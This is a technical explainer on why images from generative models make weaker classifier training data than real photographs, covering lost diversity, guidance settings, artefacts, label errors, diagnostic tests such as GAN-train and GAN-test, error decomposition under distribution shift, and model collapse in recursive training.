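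The oldest model made the best training set and the newest made the worst, but accuracy did not fall steadily in between. Stable Diffusion 3.0 beat both full models from 2023. Some of the lowest scores came from distilled models, which learn to produce in a few steps what a full model produces in dozens. SDXL Turbo scored 20 points below SDXL. The trend also appeared in segmentation, where a model marks the pixels that belong to each object. Models trained on real photographs scored 75.2 out of 100 for overlap with the correct outlines, compared with 49.3 for those trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 12.6 for those trained on images from Qwen-Image.

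The last column rules out a simple failure to learn. A classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures correctly classified 97.9% of new pictures from Qwen-Image but 9.9% of real photographs. By the inequality that Kua and Song use, the total variation distance between the generated and real images is at least 0.88, though that figure alone doesn't identify the cause.

### Narrow or displaced

Adamkiewicz and colleagues looked for missing content by using CLIP features to measure density (how heavily generated pictures crowd around real ones) and coverage (the share of real pictures with a generated one nearby). They plot the scores but don't list the values. Classifiers tended to be more accurate when coverage was higher and density lower. Many of the worst training sets combined high density with low coverage, the usual sign that a generator's output is concentrated in a narrow range. The sample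 pictures fit this reading, since newer models tend to put the object in the center against a plain or blurred background.

Other generators, including SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1, had low density as well as low coverage, a pattern that a lack of variety alone would not produce. Their images lay away from the real ones instead of clustering within one part of the real distribution. Some of these models tend towards an artistic style unless the prompt prevents it.

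Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared the two transfer tests. Classifiers trained on photographs did comparatively well on generated pictures (the real-to-synthetic test), but classifiers trained on generated pictures did badly on photographs (the synthetic-to-real test). The difference grew with newer models. A shortage of hard cases among the generated pictures would explain this, as with the smiling faces of 2018.

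*Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for images of physical trauma. Classifiers trained on real images found a larger share of the true cases among generated examples than among matched real ones. This is weaker evidence because the researchers picked about 50 examples per generator by hand, and people tend to pick clear ones.

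### Captions from real photographs

Adamkiewicz and colleagues also tried longer prompts. A language model, GPT-4.1-nano, described each real training photograph in two or three sentences, including its background and visible objects, and the researchers put the class name in front. Classifiers trained on the resulting pictures were more accurate, coverage rose, and the two transfer tests moved closer together. The gain was largest for generators that did badly with class names alone. (The results section says that captions lowered density, while the discussion says that they raised it.)

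The captions changed only the prompts, so the generators must already have been able to produce much of the missing variety. When the researchers used only 100 captions per class and generated five pictures from each, the repetition did the most harm to the generators that captions had helped most. Pictures from these generators follow the prompt closely but vary little when it stays the same, so the variety has to come from the prompts.

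Captions can also correct labels by clarifying ambiguous class names. One of the 200 names, "crane", could mean a bird or a machine, but a caption describing a building site indicates the machine. Some of the gain may therefore come from images showing the right object rather than from greater variety.

The method is a best case, as Adamkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge, because it requires real photographs to caption, and someone who must do without real photographs can't use it. The captions copy the real training set's mix of scenes and viewpoints into the generated set, and a narrow generator lacks that mix.

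### Guidance explains much of the decline

Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Useful*, found that much of the decline depends on how people use the newer models. They generated 500 pictures for each of 100 ImageNet classes, replaced some ambiguous class names, and again trained a ResNet-50. Training on real photographs gave 77.1% accuracy. The table lists generators roughly from oldest to newest, without distilled versions. "Weak" means a guidance scale of 2 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, the lowest setting for FLUX.1-dev, which has guidance built in, and no guidance for the others.

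| Generator | Class names, strong guidance | Class names, weak or no guidance | Captions of real photographs, weak or no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32.9% | 52.1% | 57.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 30.0% | 49.8% | 53.5% |
| SDXL | 28.6% | 32.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 21.1% | 44.9% | – |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12.6% | 30.6% | – |
| Z-Image | 17.6% | 45.6% | – |
| FLUX.2-klein base | 23.6% | 45.1% | 63.0% |

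With class names and weak guidance, the two newest models trailed Stable Diffusion 1.5 by about 7 points. With captions, FLUX.2-klein base was nearly 6 points ahead of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so newer generators do not always make worse training data. Using the same guidance scale for every model, as Adamkiewicz and colleagues did, can also exaggerate the decline. FLUX.2-klein base does best with no guidance, so at a scale of 2 it scored only 34.8% with class names, 17 points below Stable Diffusion 1.5.

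The timing of guidance supports an explanation based on diversity. A diffusion model settles the broad layout of a picture in its early steps and the details later. For FLUX.2-klein base, Bartkowiak and colleagues found that guidance in only the first 10 of 50 steps caused 17.5 of the 21.4 points of lost accuracy, and guidance that began after step 20 caused none. If guidance lowered accuracy mainly by spoiling fine texture, the late steps should have mattered more.

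Distilled models showed the same pattern. A classifier trained on pictures from the fast version of FLUX.2-klein reached 17.1% accuracy. Retraining only the first step of the fast model to imitate the unguided full model raised this to 43.8%. A shortage of samples was not the main problem, since going from 100 to 3,000 pictures per class from the original fast model raised accuracy only from 12.6% to 19.5%, while 100 per class from the retrained version gave 24.4%.

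Bartkowiak and colleagues then compared 186 generated sets, all made with class-name prompts. Within each family of generators, recall had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the accuracy of the classifier trained on each set. For coverage, the correlation was 0.30 with DINOv3 features and 0.63 with CLIP features. Accuracy tended to be lower for sets whose images an existing classifier recognized more easily (−0.54). If images of the wrong object caused most of the errors, one would expect the opposite. However, the sets share prompts and random seeds, and many differ only slightly in their settings, so they are not 186 independent tests. Among the 12 SDXL sets, the correlation with recall was only 0.20.

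Longer prompts do not always help. When a language model wrote descriptions from only the class names, accuracy for the unguided FLUX.2-klein base was 42.9%, compared with 45.1% for plain class names and 63.0% for captions. The descriptions were somewhat shorter than the captions, but the 20-point gap suggests that the captions helped mainly because they contained information about real photographs.

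Preference tuning did not always lower classifier accuracy. SRPO, which improved most diversity scores in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, raised the accuracy for FLUX.1-dev from 12.6% to 15.7%.

Even the best result, 63.0%, is 14 points below the result with real photographs. Bartkowiak and colleagues also developed their method on the same 100 classes, although fixed versions of it brought large gains on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Lost variety accounts for much of the difference between settings of one generator, but these experiments don't show how much of the 14-point gap it explains.

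### Adding generated pictures to real ones

Many people add generated pictures to real data instead of replacing it. A generator that lacks diversity should do less harm this way, because the real pictures still cover what it misses. Ravuri and Vinyals found that adding BigGAN-deep pictures to the full ImageNet training set raised top-5 accuracy by about 0.2 points at best. This gain came with tight truncation, the setting that produced the worst training sets when the generated pictures were used alone.

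Azizi and colleagues obtained larger gains with the fine-tuned Imagen. Adding 1.2 million generated images to the 1.2 million real ones raised a ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy from 76.4% to 78.1% (they trained for longer here than in their main test). With 4.8 million generated images the gain disappeared, and with 10.8 million accuracy was 2.7 points lower than with real data alone. As the generated share grows, the classifier learns more of the generator's distribution, including its gaps and flaws.

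Imagen was trained on a huge collection of other pictures before ImageNet, so part of the benefit may come from that extra data. Kua and Song (November 2026) removed this advantage by training every generator only on the classifier's own training set. They tested four generators and four classifiers on six datasets, adding at most eight generated pictures for each real one. The table shows classifier accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, when the generated pictures came from DDPM, a diffusion model.

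| Classifier | Real pictures only | One generated picture added per real one | One altered real picture added per real one | Eight generated pictures added per real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 41.9% | 47.3% | 46.6% | 65.7% |
| Swin-T | 58.7% | 63.9% | 61.4% | 72.2% |
| ViT | 58.7% | 63.1% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 76.7% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.1% |

The three weaker classifiers gained a great deal, partly because they trained for more steps. Kua and Song fixed the number of passes through the training set, so adding pictures also added training steps. The fourth column controls for this by adding the same number of ordinary augmented pictures, which are real pictures that a program has cropped, flipped or otherwise altered. In this table, augmentation achieved between half and 86% of the gain from adding one generated picture per real one. Across the whole study, it matched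 most of the largest gains with the same number of training steps, and it doesn't require training a generator.

Generated pictures helped most when the classifier was less accurate to begin with. With only a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training data, adding one DDPM picture per real one raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 51.1% to 53.5%, but with all the data it lowered accuracy slightly. Ordinary augmentation did better with the same fifth of the data, reaching 55.6%.

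The generated pictures did more harm on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images. Adding eight DDPM pictures per real one cut the ViT's accuracy from 77.6% to 72.6%. Label shift does not explain this loss. The generated pictures also introduced label shift, because they were split equally among the classes while 67% of the real pictures belong to a single class. But adding altered real pictures with the same equal split raised accuracy to 78.4%.

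To explain such differences, Kua and Song bound the classifier's excess risk, here its risk beyond that of the best classifier of its type. With α generated pictures per real one and n real ones, two terms of the bound are

2α/(1 + α) · d and √(log(1/δ) / ((1 + α)n))

where d is the total variation distance between real and generated data, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. Adding generated pictures raises the first term, because they come from the wrong distribution, and lowers the second, because there are more of them.

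The bound describes the trade-off but predicts the results poorly. For CIFAR-10 and VP-SDE, another diffusion model in the study, d is at least about 0.03. Adding one generated picture per real one therefore raises the first term by at least 3 percentage points and lowers the second by only about 0.2 points (with 45,000 real pictures and δ = 0.05). Yet the ViT's accuracy rose by 3.7 points.

The direction of the effect fits the covariate-shift account better. On five of the six datasets, generators with a larger estimated minimum for d tended to help less. On CIFAR-10, this minimum was 0.77 for the variational autoencoder, whose pictures are blurry, and no more than 0.10 for the other three generators. Because d reflects both blur and missing content, the comparison doesn't show how much of the harm came from lost diversity.

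## Telling diversity loss from other causes of error

Suppose the pet-door company trains a classifier on generated pictures, and the classifier makes more mistakes at real doors than one trained on real pictures. Lost diversity could explain this, but so could wrong labels, image artefacts, too few samples, a generator that copies its training set, or a classifier too simple for the task. To find the cause, the company can change one thing at a time and see whether the difference in error rate changes. It will need some labelled real pictures, because testing only on generated data can't reveal mistakes on inputs the generator never produces.

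### GAN-train and GAN-test

The check that needs the fewest resources uses two tests, which Shmelkov and colleagues call GAN-train and GAN-test. GAN-train (synthetic-to-real) measures how well a classifier trained on generated data recognizes real data, and GAN-test (real-to-synthetic) measures how well a classifier trained on real data recognizes generated data. The researchers compare both scores with the accuracy of the real-trained classifier on new real pictures.

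| Dataset and generator | Trained and tested on real pictures | GAN-train | GAN-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, SNGAN | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10, SNGAN | 92.8% | 82.2% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, DCGAN | 92.8% | 65.0% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100, SNGAN | 69.4% | 45.0% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-100, PixelCNN++ | 69.4% | 4.8% | 27.5% |
| ImageNet (128 by 128 pixels), SNGAN | 59.1% | 9.3% | 39.5% |

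If GAN-test is close to the accuracy on real pictures while GAN-train is far below it, the individual pictures are recognizable but the collection probably lacks variety. If GAN-test is also low, as it is for DCGAN's pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, many pictures are unrealistic or show the wrong class.

Most rows fall between these patterns. Shmelkov and colleagues conclude that the CIFAR-100 images from PixelCNN++, which generates images pixel by pixel, are of acceptable quality but lack diversity. But the classifier trained on real images got nearly three-quarters of them wrong, so poor quality must account for a good part of the 4.8%.

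GAN-train and GAN-test together still reveal more than a single score such as FID. Shmelkov and colleagues added the same noise to all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and to a random 5,000 of them. The FID barely differed (27.1 for the full set and 29.6 for the smaller one), and GAN-test was 95% for both, but GAN-train was 91% for the full set and 80% for the smaller one. The smaller set was an unbiased sample of the larger one, though, so a low GAN-train score can also result from having too few images.

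Judging the images by eye is a poor substitute for either test. Five people compared CIFAR-100 images from SNGAN with images from a large version of another GAN, WGAN-GP, and showed no clear preference, choosing SNGAN's as more realistic in 230 of 500 trials. But GAN-train accuracy was 45.0% for SNGAN and 26.7% for WGAN-GP.

### Splitting a rise in error between inputs and labels

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method that divides a classifier's rise in error between changed inputs and changed labels. The obvious approach is to compare the classifier's errors under the two label rules for the same inputs. That is possible only for inputs that occur in both distributions, so they define a shared distribution S, which is high only where P_G and P_T are both high:

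S(x) ∝ P_G(x) · P_T(x) / [P_G(x) + P_T(x)]

Let e_G(x) be the classifier's error rate on input x when the labels follow the generated data, and e_T(x) its error rate when they follow the real data. The rise in error from generated to real data is then the sum of three terms:

| Term | Formula | When it is large |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | E_S[e_G] − E_G[e_G] | Inputs that occur in both datasets are harder than typical generated ones |
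| Labels | E_S[e_T − e_G] | The same inputs have different labels in real data |
| New inputs | E_T[e_T] − E_S[e_T] | The classifier does badly on real inputs that the generator rarely or never produces |

Suppose there are only two kinds of picture, one that the generator produces often and one that it produces rarely.

| | Common kind | Rare kind |
|---|---|---|
| Share of generated data | 0.90 | 0.10 |
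| Share of real data | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Share of the shared distribution | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Error rate under generated labels | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Error rate under real labels | 0.07 | 0.30 |

The shared shares are 0.9 × 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.36 and 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.08, rescaled to add up to 1. The classifier's error rate is 6.5% on generated data and 16.2% on real data, a rise of 9.7 points. Moving from the generated shares to the shared ones raises the error from 6.5% to 7.7%, so familiar inputs account for 1.2 points of the rise. Switching to the real labels raises it to 11.2%, so labels account for 3.5 points. Moving to the real shares raises it to 16.2%, so new inputs account for the remaining 5.0 points.

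Both input terms here come from the same rare kind of picture, and Cai and colleagues warn against reading much into the split between them. The two terms total 6.2 points, which is the part that covariate shift could explain.

The company can estimate the terms without knowing P_G or P_T. It trains a domain classifier to tell real pictures from generated ones, using equal numbers of each or correcting for unequal numbers. If c(x) is the estimated probability that a picture is real, the company weights each error on held-out generated pictures by c(x) and each error on held-out real pictures by 1 − c(x). Dividing each weighted sum by its total weight gives the two averages over S. In the example, c(x) is 0.4 for the common kind and 0.8 for the rare kind. These weights never exceed 1, so they avoid the huge values that make density ratios unstable. The domain classifier must not have trained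 on the pictures it weights. Repeating the calculation on resampled data gives standard errors.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data, with shifts whose cause they knew, by predicting whether people had jobs.

| Shift | Familiar inputs | Labels | New inputs | Remedy | Accuracy on the target population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From West Virginia to Maryland, with education left out of the inputs | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education | 61% to 70% |
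| From people aged 25 or under to everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Collect data on all ages | 66% to 73% |
| From a sample with too many young people to everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the sample | 69% to 80% |

The largest term matched the true cause of error in every case, and most standard errors were below one point. The last two rows resemble cases where a generator never produces a group and where it produces the group too rarely.

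### What the split can hide

How much error is attributed to inputs and how much to labels depends on which inputs are used to compare the label rules. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) start from a simpler two-term split that compares the rules on real inputs instead of shared ones. In the example above, this split would attribute 4.5 points to inputs and 5.2 to labels, reversing their order. This happens because the label rules differ most for the rare kind of picture, which is more common in real data than in the shared distribution. Neither split is wrong, so a difference of a point or two between the terms proves little. The simpler split also requires the generated label rule for every real input, and generated data cannot provide this rule for inputs the generator never produces.

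Singh and colleagues are mainly concerned that averages hide differences between groups. If the change of labels made the classifier 5 points worse on cats and 5 points better on dogs, the label term could be zero. Their method searches for any subgroup above a chosen size whose error rises by more than a chosen tolerance, and tests inputs and labels separately. The company could get part of the benefit by computing the terms separately for dogs and cats, or for each view.

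The label term can include some of the effect of diversity loss, so a large label term does not prove that labels are wrong. When one class loses more diversity than another, P(y | x) changes even if every label is correct.

Artefacts are the greater difficulty for pictures. They change P(x), so the method counts any harm they cause as input shift, as it does the harm from missing views. They also make the shared distribution hard to estimate. If every generated picture has a visible fingerprint, c(x) will be close to 0 for nearly all of them, and the weighted average will depend on the few that the domain classifier wrongly labels as photographs. Cai and colleagues state that the decomposition is invalid when the two distributions share no support.

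One way round this is to train the domain classifier on a few features instead of the whole image, but the result then depends on which features are used. Cai and colleagues showed this with two networks that classified land use in satellite images. Both had trained on images from before 2013 and did worse on images from 2016 onwards. One had ordinary training, while the other, DANN, had also learned features that look alike in old and new images.

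| Network | Familiar inputs | Labels | New inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| DANN | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 7.0 |

The images were the same in both cases, and the total error was nearly the same. DANN's features hid most of the change in inputs, and the errors appeared instead as a change in the relation between features and labels.

For generated pictures, it may be better to pass the real test photographs through the generator's autoencoder first, so that the domain classifier has to rely more on content. The company should also measure the classifier's errors on both the original and the reconstructed photographs, since any difference in errors is due to the autoencoder's fingerprint.

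The decomposition also explains only one classifier's drop in accuracy from generated to real data, not the gap between that classifier and one trained on real data. The drop and the gap can be very different. In experiments by Adamkiewicz and colleagues, classifiers trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL were both 30.5% accurate on real photographs, 42.5 points below a classifier trained on photographs. On new generated pictures, they were 51.6% and 83.2% accurate, so their accuracy dropped by 21.1 and 52.7 points. SDXL's pictures were easier to classify, and its larger drop does not mean that they were worse training data. To explain the gap, the company has to retrain, changing one feature of the training set each time.

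### Changing only the labels

The company can keep the generated pictures and replace their labels with an annotator's. If accuracy on real pictures rises, the requested labels were causing errors, as He and colleagues found for texts from GPT-2. The result is easier to interpret if the annotator gives only its top answer, not soft labels, and also relabels the real training pictures used for comparison.

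Automatic filters are less reliable as a check on labels. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) kept the 30% of pictures in each class that CLIP scored as most similar to the class name. Three generated "flutes" that were obviously wrong to a person scored 0.263 to 0.285, while 0.249 was enough to put a real picture in the top 30% for that class. On average, generated pictures scored at least as high as real ones, although they were worse for training.

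Someone should therefore check the labels on a random sample of the generated pictures. If none of 100 labels is wrong, the true error rate is probably below 3%.

### Drawing more samples

If the company's only problem is that it has too few generated pictures, generating more will help about as much as adding real ones would. If accuracy levels off well below that of the classifier trained on real pictures, a shortage of samples is not the main problem.

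A slow rise in accuracy is harder to interpret. Even a classifier that can express the true rule needs a larger sample when the proportions are wrong, so its accuracy keeps rising but stays below what the same amount of real data would give. Geng and colleagues found this pattern for pictures of aircraft models, where 500,000 generated pictures were about as useful as 15,000 real ones. Wrong details in the pictures could also produce a slow rise, so the curve alone does not identify the cause.

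On the other tasks, adding generated pictures sometimes lowered accuracy, which a shortage of samples cannot explain. For a set of textures, accuracy rose up to 110,000 generated pictures and then fell. For ImageNet, flowers and cars, larger generated sets consistently lowered the model's accuracy when it was used without further training.

Experiments also need to control the amount of training, because a larger dataset usually means more training steps. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) mixed real and generated satellite tiles in equal numbers and kept the number of steps fixed. Generated tiles therefore replaced real ones in training, and performance fell. This shows that generated tiles helped less per training step than real ones, but not that adding them with extra training would do harm. The proportions within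 the generated tiles were also wrong, since real tiles with a river contained about 2.7 times as much river as generated tiles with one.

### Looking for copies

A generator that copies training images can get the same two scores as one that invents images within too narrow a range. Shmelkov and colleagues note that a generator that memorized a single image would score very well on GAN-test. To look for copying, they used a classifier's features to find the five CIFAR-10 training images closest to each image they took from SNGAN.

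A close match between a generated picture and a training picture is on its own weak evidence of copying, because two genuine photographs of the same breed can also be alike. The company should compare how far generated pictures and new real pictures are from their nearest training pictures. If the generated pictures are much closer, the generator is probably copying. The choice of features affects these distances, since a network trained to name classes may treat two different pictures of a poodle as nearly identical.

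Copying can also make a generator look useful. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* tested several generators on 362 pictures of simulated injuries. A classifier trained only on the few real pictures always predicted the most common class, so the researchers enlarged every class to 2,000 pictures. StyleGAN2 often produced near-copies, and they warn that memorization may have inflated its score. Copies can help simply by balancing the classes, so generated pictures should be compared with plain duplicates, as the researchers did. They also kept all pictures of one person in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a copied training picture could have resembled a test picture of the same person.

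The same study found different faults in different generators. DreamBooth, a method for fine-tuning an image generator on a few examples, made coherent pictures that were very similar. IP-Adapter, which uses a reference picture as its prompt, made much more varied pictures, but some showed impossible anatomy. No generator consistently beat ordinary alterations of the real pictures.

### Changing the classifier

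The company can test whether its classifier is too simple by repeating the comparison with a more flexible one, trained once on real pictures and once on generated ones. If the gap between the two versions shrinks, the original classifier was too simple. If the gap widens, the flexible classifier may be relying on fingerprints, as the ResNets of 2018 probably did.

Another check is to train one classifier on real and generated pictures together. If a simple classifier then does well on both, it was not too simple to fit both with one rule. The check is less informative for a deep network, which can tell real pictures from generated ones and apply a different rule to each. The network that Odunlami and colleagues trained with inverted labels probably did this.

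### Real pictures from the generator's own training data

Geng and colleagues compared training on generated pictures with training on real pictures from the generator's own training data. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 because its training data, LAION-2B, were public. For each of five classification tasks, they built one set by generating pictures of each class and another by searching LAION-2B for captions or pictures that matched the class. They filtered both sets in the same way and further trained a CLIP image model on each.

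The table shows the results for aircraft models. "Final layer retrained" means that the model's last layer was then fitted to real labelled pictures from the benchmark, and "used directly" means that this step was skipped.

| Pictures used for further training | Final layer retrained | Used directly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | – |
| 139,000 generated | 68.7% | – |
| 250,000 generated | 70.7% | – |
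| 500,000 generated | about 72% | 28.9% |
| 15,000 retrieved | about 72% | 39.5% |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7% | – |

When the number of pictures was equal, training on pictures retrieved from the generator's training data matched or beat training on generated ones on all five tasks. The generator's training data must therefore have contained useful information that its output lacked, so narrow source data cannot explain the whole gap. The retrieved set might have included pictures from the benchmarks' own training sets, but removing these (1.9% of the pictures on average) made little difference.

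The last column shows what kind of information the generated pictures lacked. The model learned equally useful features from 500,000 generated pictures and from 15,000 retrieved ones, but it was 10.6 points worse at naming aircraft after training on the generated ones. Geng and colleagues suggest that the generated pictures looked broadly like aircraft but had the wrong details. A real Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, while the generated ones often had other arrangements. This is a fault of fidelity or labelling rather than diversity, because no real A320 looks like that.

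Two more results suggest that a lack of varied scenes was not the main problem for aircraft. Prompting the generator with captions of the retrieved pictures, which should have copied much of their variety, worked no better than using prompts from a language model. Adding generated pictures to all 139,000 retrieved ones lowered accuracy, even though the real pictures still covered whatever the generator missed. Too many typical pictures could have caused some of this drop, but wrong details in the generated pictures explain it more easily. Variety may matter more for general ImageNet classes, where Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that captions of real photographs raised accuracy.

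### Adding artefacts to real pictures

The clearest way to test the effect of artefacts is to add them to real training photographs, which leaves the scenes and labels unchanged. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed their ImageNet photographs through the autoencoders of three generators, trained a ResNet-50 on the reconstructions and tested it on unaltered photographs. They repeated the test with filters that kept only the high frequencies (fine detail) or the low frequencies (broad shapes and shading).

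| Training photographs | Unfiltered | High frequencies only | Low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.0% | 51.6% | 64.5% |
| Through Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder | 70.5% | 37.6% | 63.1% |
| Through SDXL's autoencoder | 69.7% | 37.1% | 62.8% |
| Through Flux's autoencoder | 70.6% | 37.7% | 63.4% |

The autoencoders badly damaged the fine detail, but a classifier given the whole picture lost only about three points. A classifier trained on pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from class names lost 27.5 points, and one trained on Flux-dev pictures lost 53.7. The autoencoder alone therefore reproduces less than a tenth of either gap. This test leaves out the artefacts that the rest of the generator adds.

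Geng and colleagues included more of those artefacts by adding noise to retrieved pictures and having Stable Diffusion remove it, so that the generator redrew the details of a real scene. A strength between 0 and 1 set how much noise they added. Any amount lowered accuracy for aircraft, but accuracy for ImageNet did not fall much until the strength reached 0.5. Pictures redrawn at 0.5 had heavy artefacts, though the aircraft still had the right engines, and they were clearly better training data than pictures generated from prompts. Even at 0.6 and above, where the aircraft lost such details, the redrawn pictures were better, perhaps because they kept the composition of the originals. Artefacts therefore caused part of the gap, and content, which includes both missing variety and wrong details, caused another part.

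### Removing texture or shape

Adamkiewicz and colleagues also took the opposite approach, removing some information from both real and generated pictures. If the gap shrinks, the removed information was probably contributing to it.

For a test of shape, they used a program to convert every picture into a depth map, which records how far away each point is and discards colour and texture. They trained and tested a ResNet-50 on these maps. For a test of texture, they trained BagNet, a network that sees a picture only as patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The gap to real data was smaller with depth maps than with full pictures, and larger with patches. The frequency filters gave a similar result, with a larger gap for high frequencies than for low ones. (The description of the filters appears to swap the two definitions, because it has the high-pass filter keep the lowest fifth of the frequencies. The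 damage that autoencoders did to "high-frequency" accuracy suggests that the results use the terms in the normal way.)

These tests show that texture is a large part of the problem, but not whether the textures are wrong or merely too uniform. A generator that gave every dog the same smooth, plausible fur would do badly on the patch test even if its images had no artefacts, and Adamkiewicz and colleagues describe the fault as a lack of "textural diversity".

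Using captions of real photographs as prompts raised accuracy substantially for depth maps and low frequencies, but hardly at all for patches and high frequencies. This suggests that much of the gap in shape and layout came from missing variety that better prompts could restore. The gap in texture may also reflect missing variety, since captions rarely describe details such as the texture of fur and so may not have specified more variety there. The Kathmandu study also found that layout transferred from generated data to real data while appearance did not. Generated tiles helped with types of land whose identification depends on their surroundings, but did harm where appearance mattered.

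### Adding the missing pictures

Once the company has excluded the other causes as far as it can, it can test for diversity loss directly. It might add 500 generated pictures of dogs from behind to the training set and, in a separate run, 500 more pictures from the old prompts. If only the first run reduces mistakes on real dogs seen from behind, the lack of rear views was probably the cause. The company can use low coverage scores to help choose which pictures to add. If the generator can't produce the view properly, the company can add a few real pictures instead.

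The table lists the result each cause would produce if it acted alone. A question mark means the result is ambiguous, because it can vary for that cause or is equally strong evidence for another cause.

| Cause | GAN-test, compared with accuracy on real pictures | Larger part of the drop | Many more generated samples | New labels for the same pictures | Most telling test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
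| Some inputs never generated | Similar or higher (?) | New inputs | Accuracy levels off (?) | Little change | Adding the missing kind helps more than adding others |
| Some inputs too rare | Similar or higher (?) | Inputs, or labels if classes narrow unequally (?) | Slow rise (?) | Little change, or a gain if classes narrow unequally (?) | Adding the rare kind helps more than adding others |
| Wrong labels | Lower | Labels | Slow rise if errors are random, otherwise little change (?) | Accuracy rises | People disagree with labels in a random sample |
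| Artefacts | Similar or lower (?) | Inputs (?) | Accuracy levels off (?) | Little change | Real training pictures with the same artefacts also give poor accuracy |
| Too few samples | Similar | Little drop to divide | Accuracy rises as it does with real data | Little change | An equally small real set does as badly |
| Copying of a few training pictures | Higher (?) | Inputs (?) | Accuracy levels off (?) | Little change | Generated pictures are closer to the training set than new real ones are |
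| Classifier too simple, with wrong proportions | Similar (?) | Inputs (?) | Accuracy levels off (?) | Little change | A more flexible classifier narrows the gap |

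## Training generators on generated data

The pet-door company could use its generated pictures to train a second generator instead of a classifier, and the second generator's pictures to train a third. Whatever one generator leaves out is then missing from the next one's training data, and each round can leave out more. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues called this effect model collapse. They reported it in language models, variational autoencoders and Gaussian mixtures, and warned of "irreversible defects" in which the tails of the original distribution disappear.

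*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists three sources of error: finite samples, models that cannot represent the distribution, and training that does not find the best available model. Finite samples alone are enough to cause collapse.

### How a rare group disappears

Suppose one picture in 1,000 shows a dog in a raincoat, and the first generator produces such pictures at that rate. If it generates 1,000 pictures to train the next generator, the chance that none shows a dog in a raincoat is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. A second generator that reproduces the proportions in its training set would then never produce one, and neither would any later generator. In the other 63% of cases, the share of raincoat pictures rises to 0.0016 on average. The average share across many such chains of generators therefore stays at 0.001, even though some chains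 have lost these pictures entirely.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how long a group lasts if each model reproduces the proportions in its training set and trains only on its predecessor's output. For a small group with c examples in the original data, the chance of surviving k rounds is about

1 − exp(−c · g_k)

where g_1 is 1 and each later value is 1 − exp(−g), with g the value before it. A group with 10 examples has an even chance of lasting about 27 rounds, and one with 100 examples about 290. A larger dataset protects a group only by including more examples of it.

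Neural networks do not exactly reproduce the proportions in their training data. They may give some probability to kinds of picture that are missing from the data, or too little to kinds that are in it.

### A Gaussian refitted to its own samples

A generator can also lose spread without losing any distinct group. This happens if we repeatedly fit a Gaussian by maximum likelihood, first to n real data points and then each time to n points drawn from the previous fit. The variance estimate is the average squared distance from the sample mean, which is slightly too small on average because the sample mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. Each fit keeps on average a fraction 1 − 1/n of the variance, so t fits keep (1 − 1/n)^t. With n = 100 and t = 100, that is 37%.

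Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in the variance estimate, so the average variance over many chains stays constant. But Ott (2025) proves in the master's thesis *Context Collapse* that the variance shrinks to zero in almost every chain if n stays fixed. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a gain and a loss of the same percentage together reduce it. For example, 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The average stays constant because a few chains have very large variances.

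| Variance estimate (n = 100) | Average variance left after 100 rounds | Median variance left after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood (divide by n) | 37% | 13% |
| Unbiased (divide by n − 1) | 100% | 36% |

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the outcome of a single chain matters more than the average across many chains, because training a large language model many times is too expensive.

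For the unbiased estimate, Suresh and colleagues show that the number of rounds needed to lose most of the variance grows roughly in proportion to the sample size n. Ott shows that the variance can survive if the sample grows fast enough, for example as the square of the round number. Deliberate narrowing removes variance much faster. Guidance that halves the variance each round would leave about 0.1% of it after ten rounds, however large the samples.

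### Where covariate shift still applies

Covariate shift requires an input and a label. A generator that learns only P(x) has no separate label, so the condition that P(y | x) stays the same does not apply. P_G(x) still differs from P_T(x). A classifier that can express the true rule can learn it despite this difference, but a generator has to learn the proportions of the data themselves, so one that learns more accurately from narrow data also reproduces its lack of diversity more accurately.

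A language model does have something like a label. It splits the probability of a text into a product of next-token probabilities:

P(x_1, …, x_L) = P(x_1) · P(x_2 | x_1) · … · P(x_L | x_1, …, x_(L−1))

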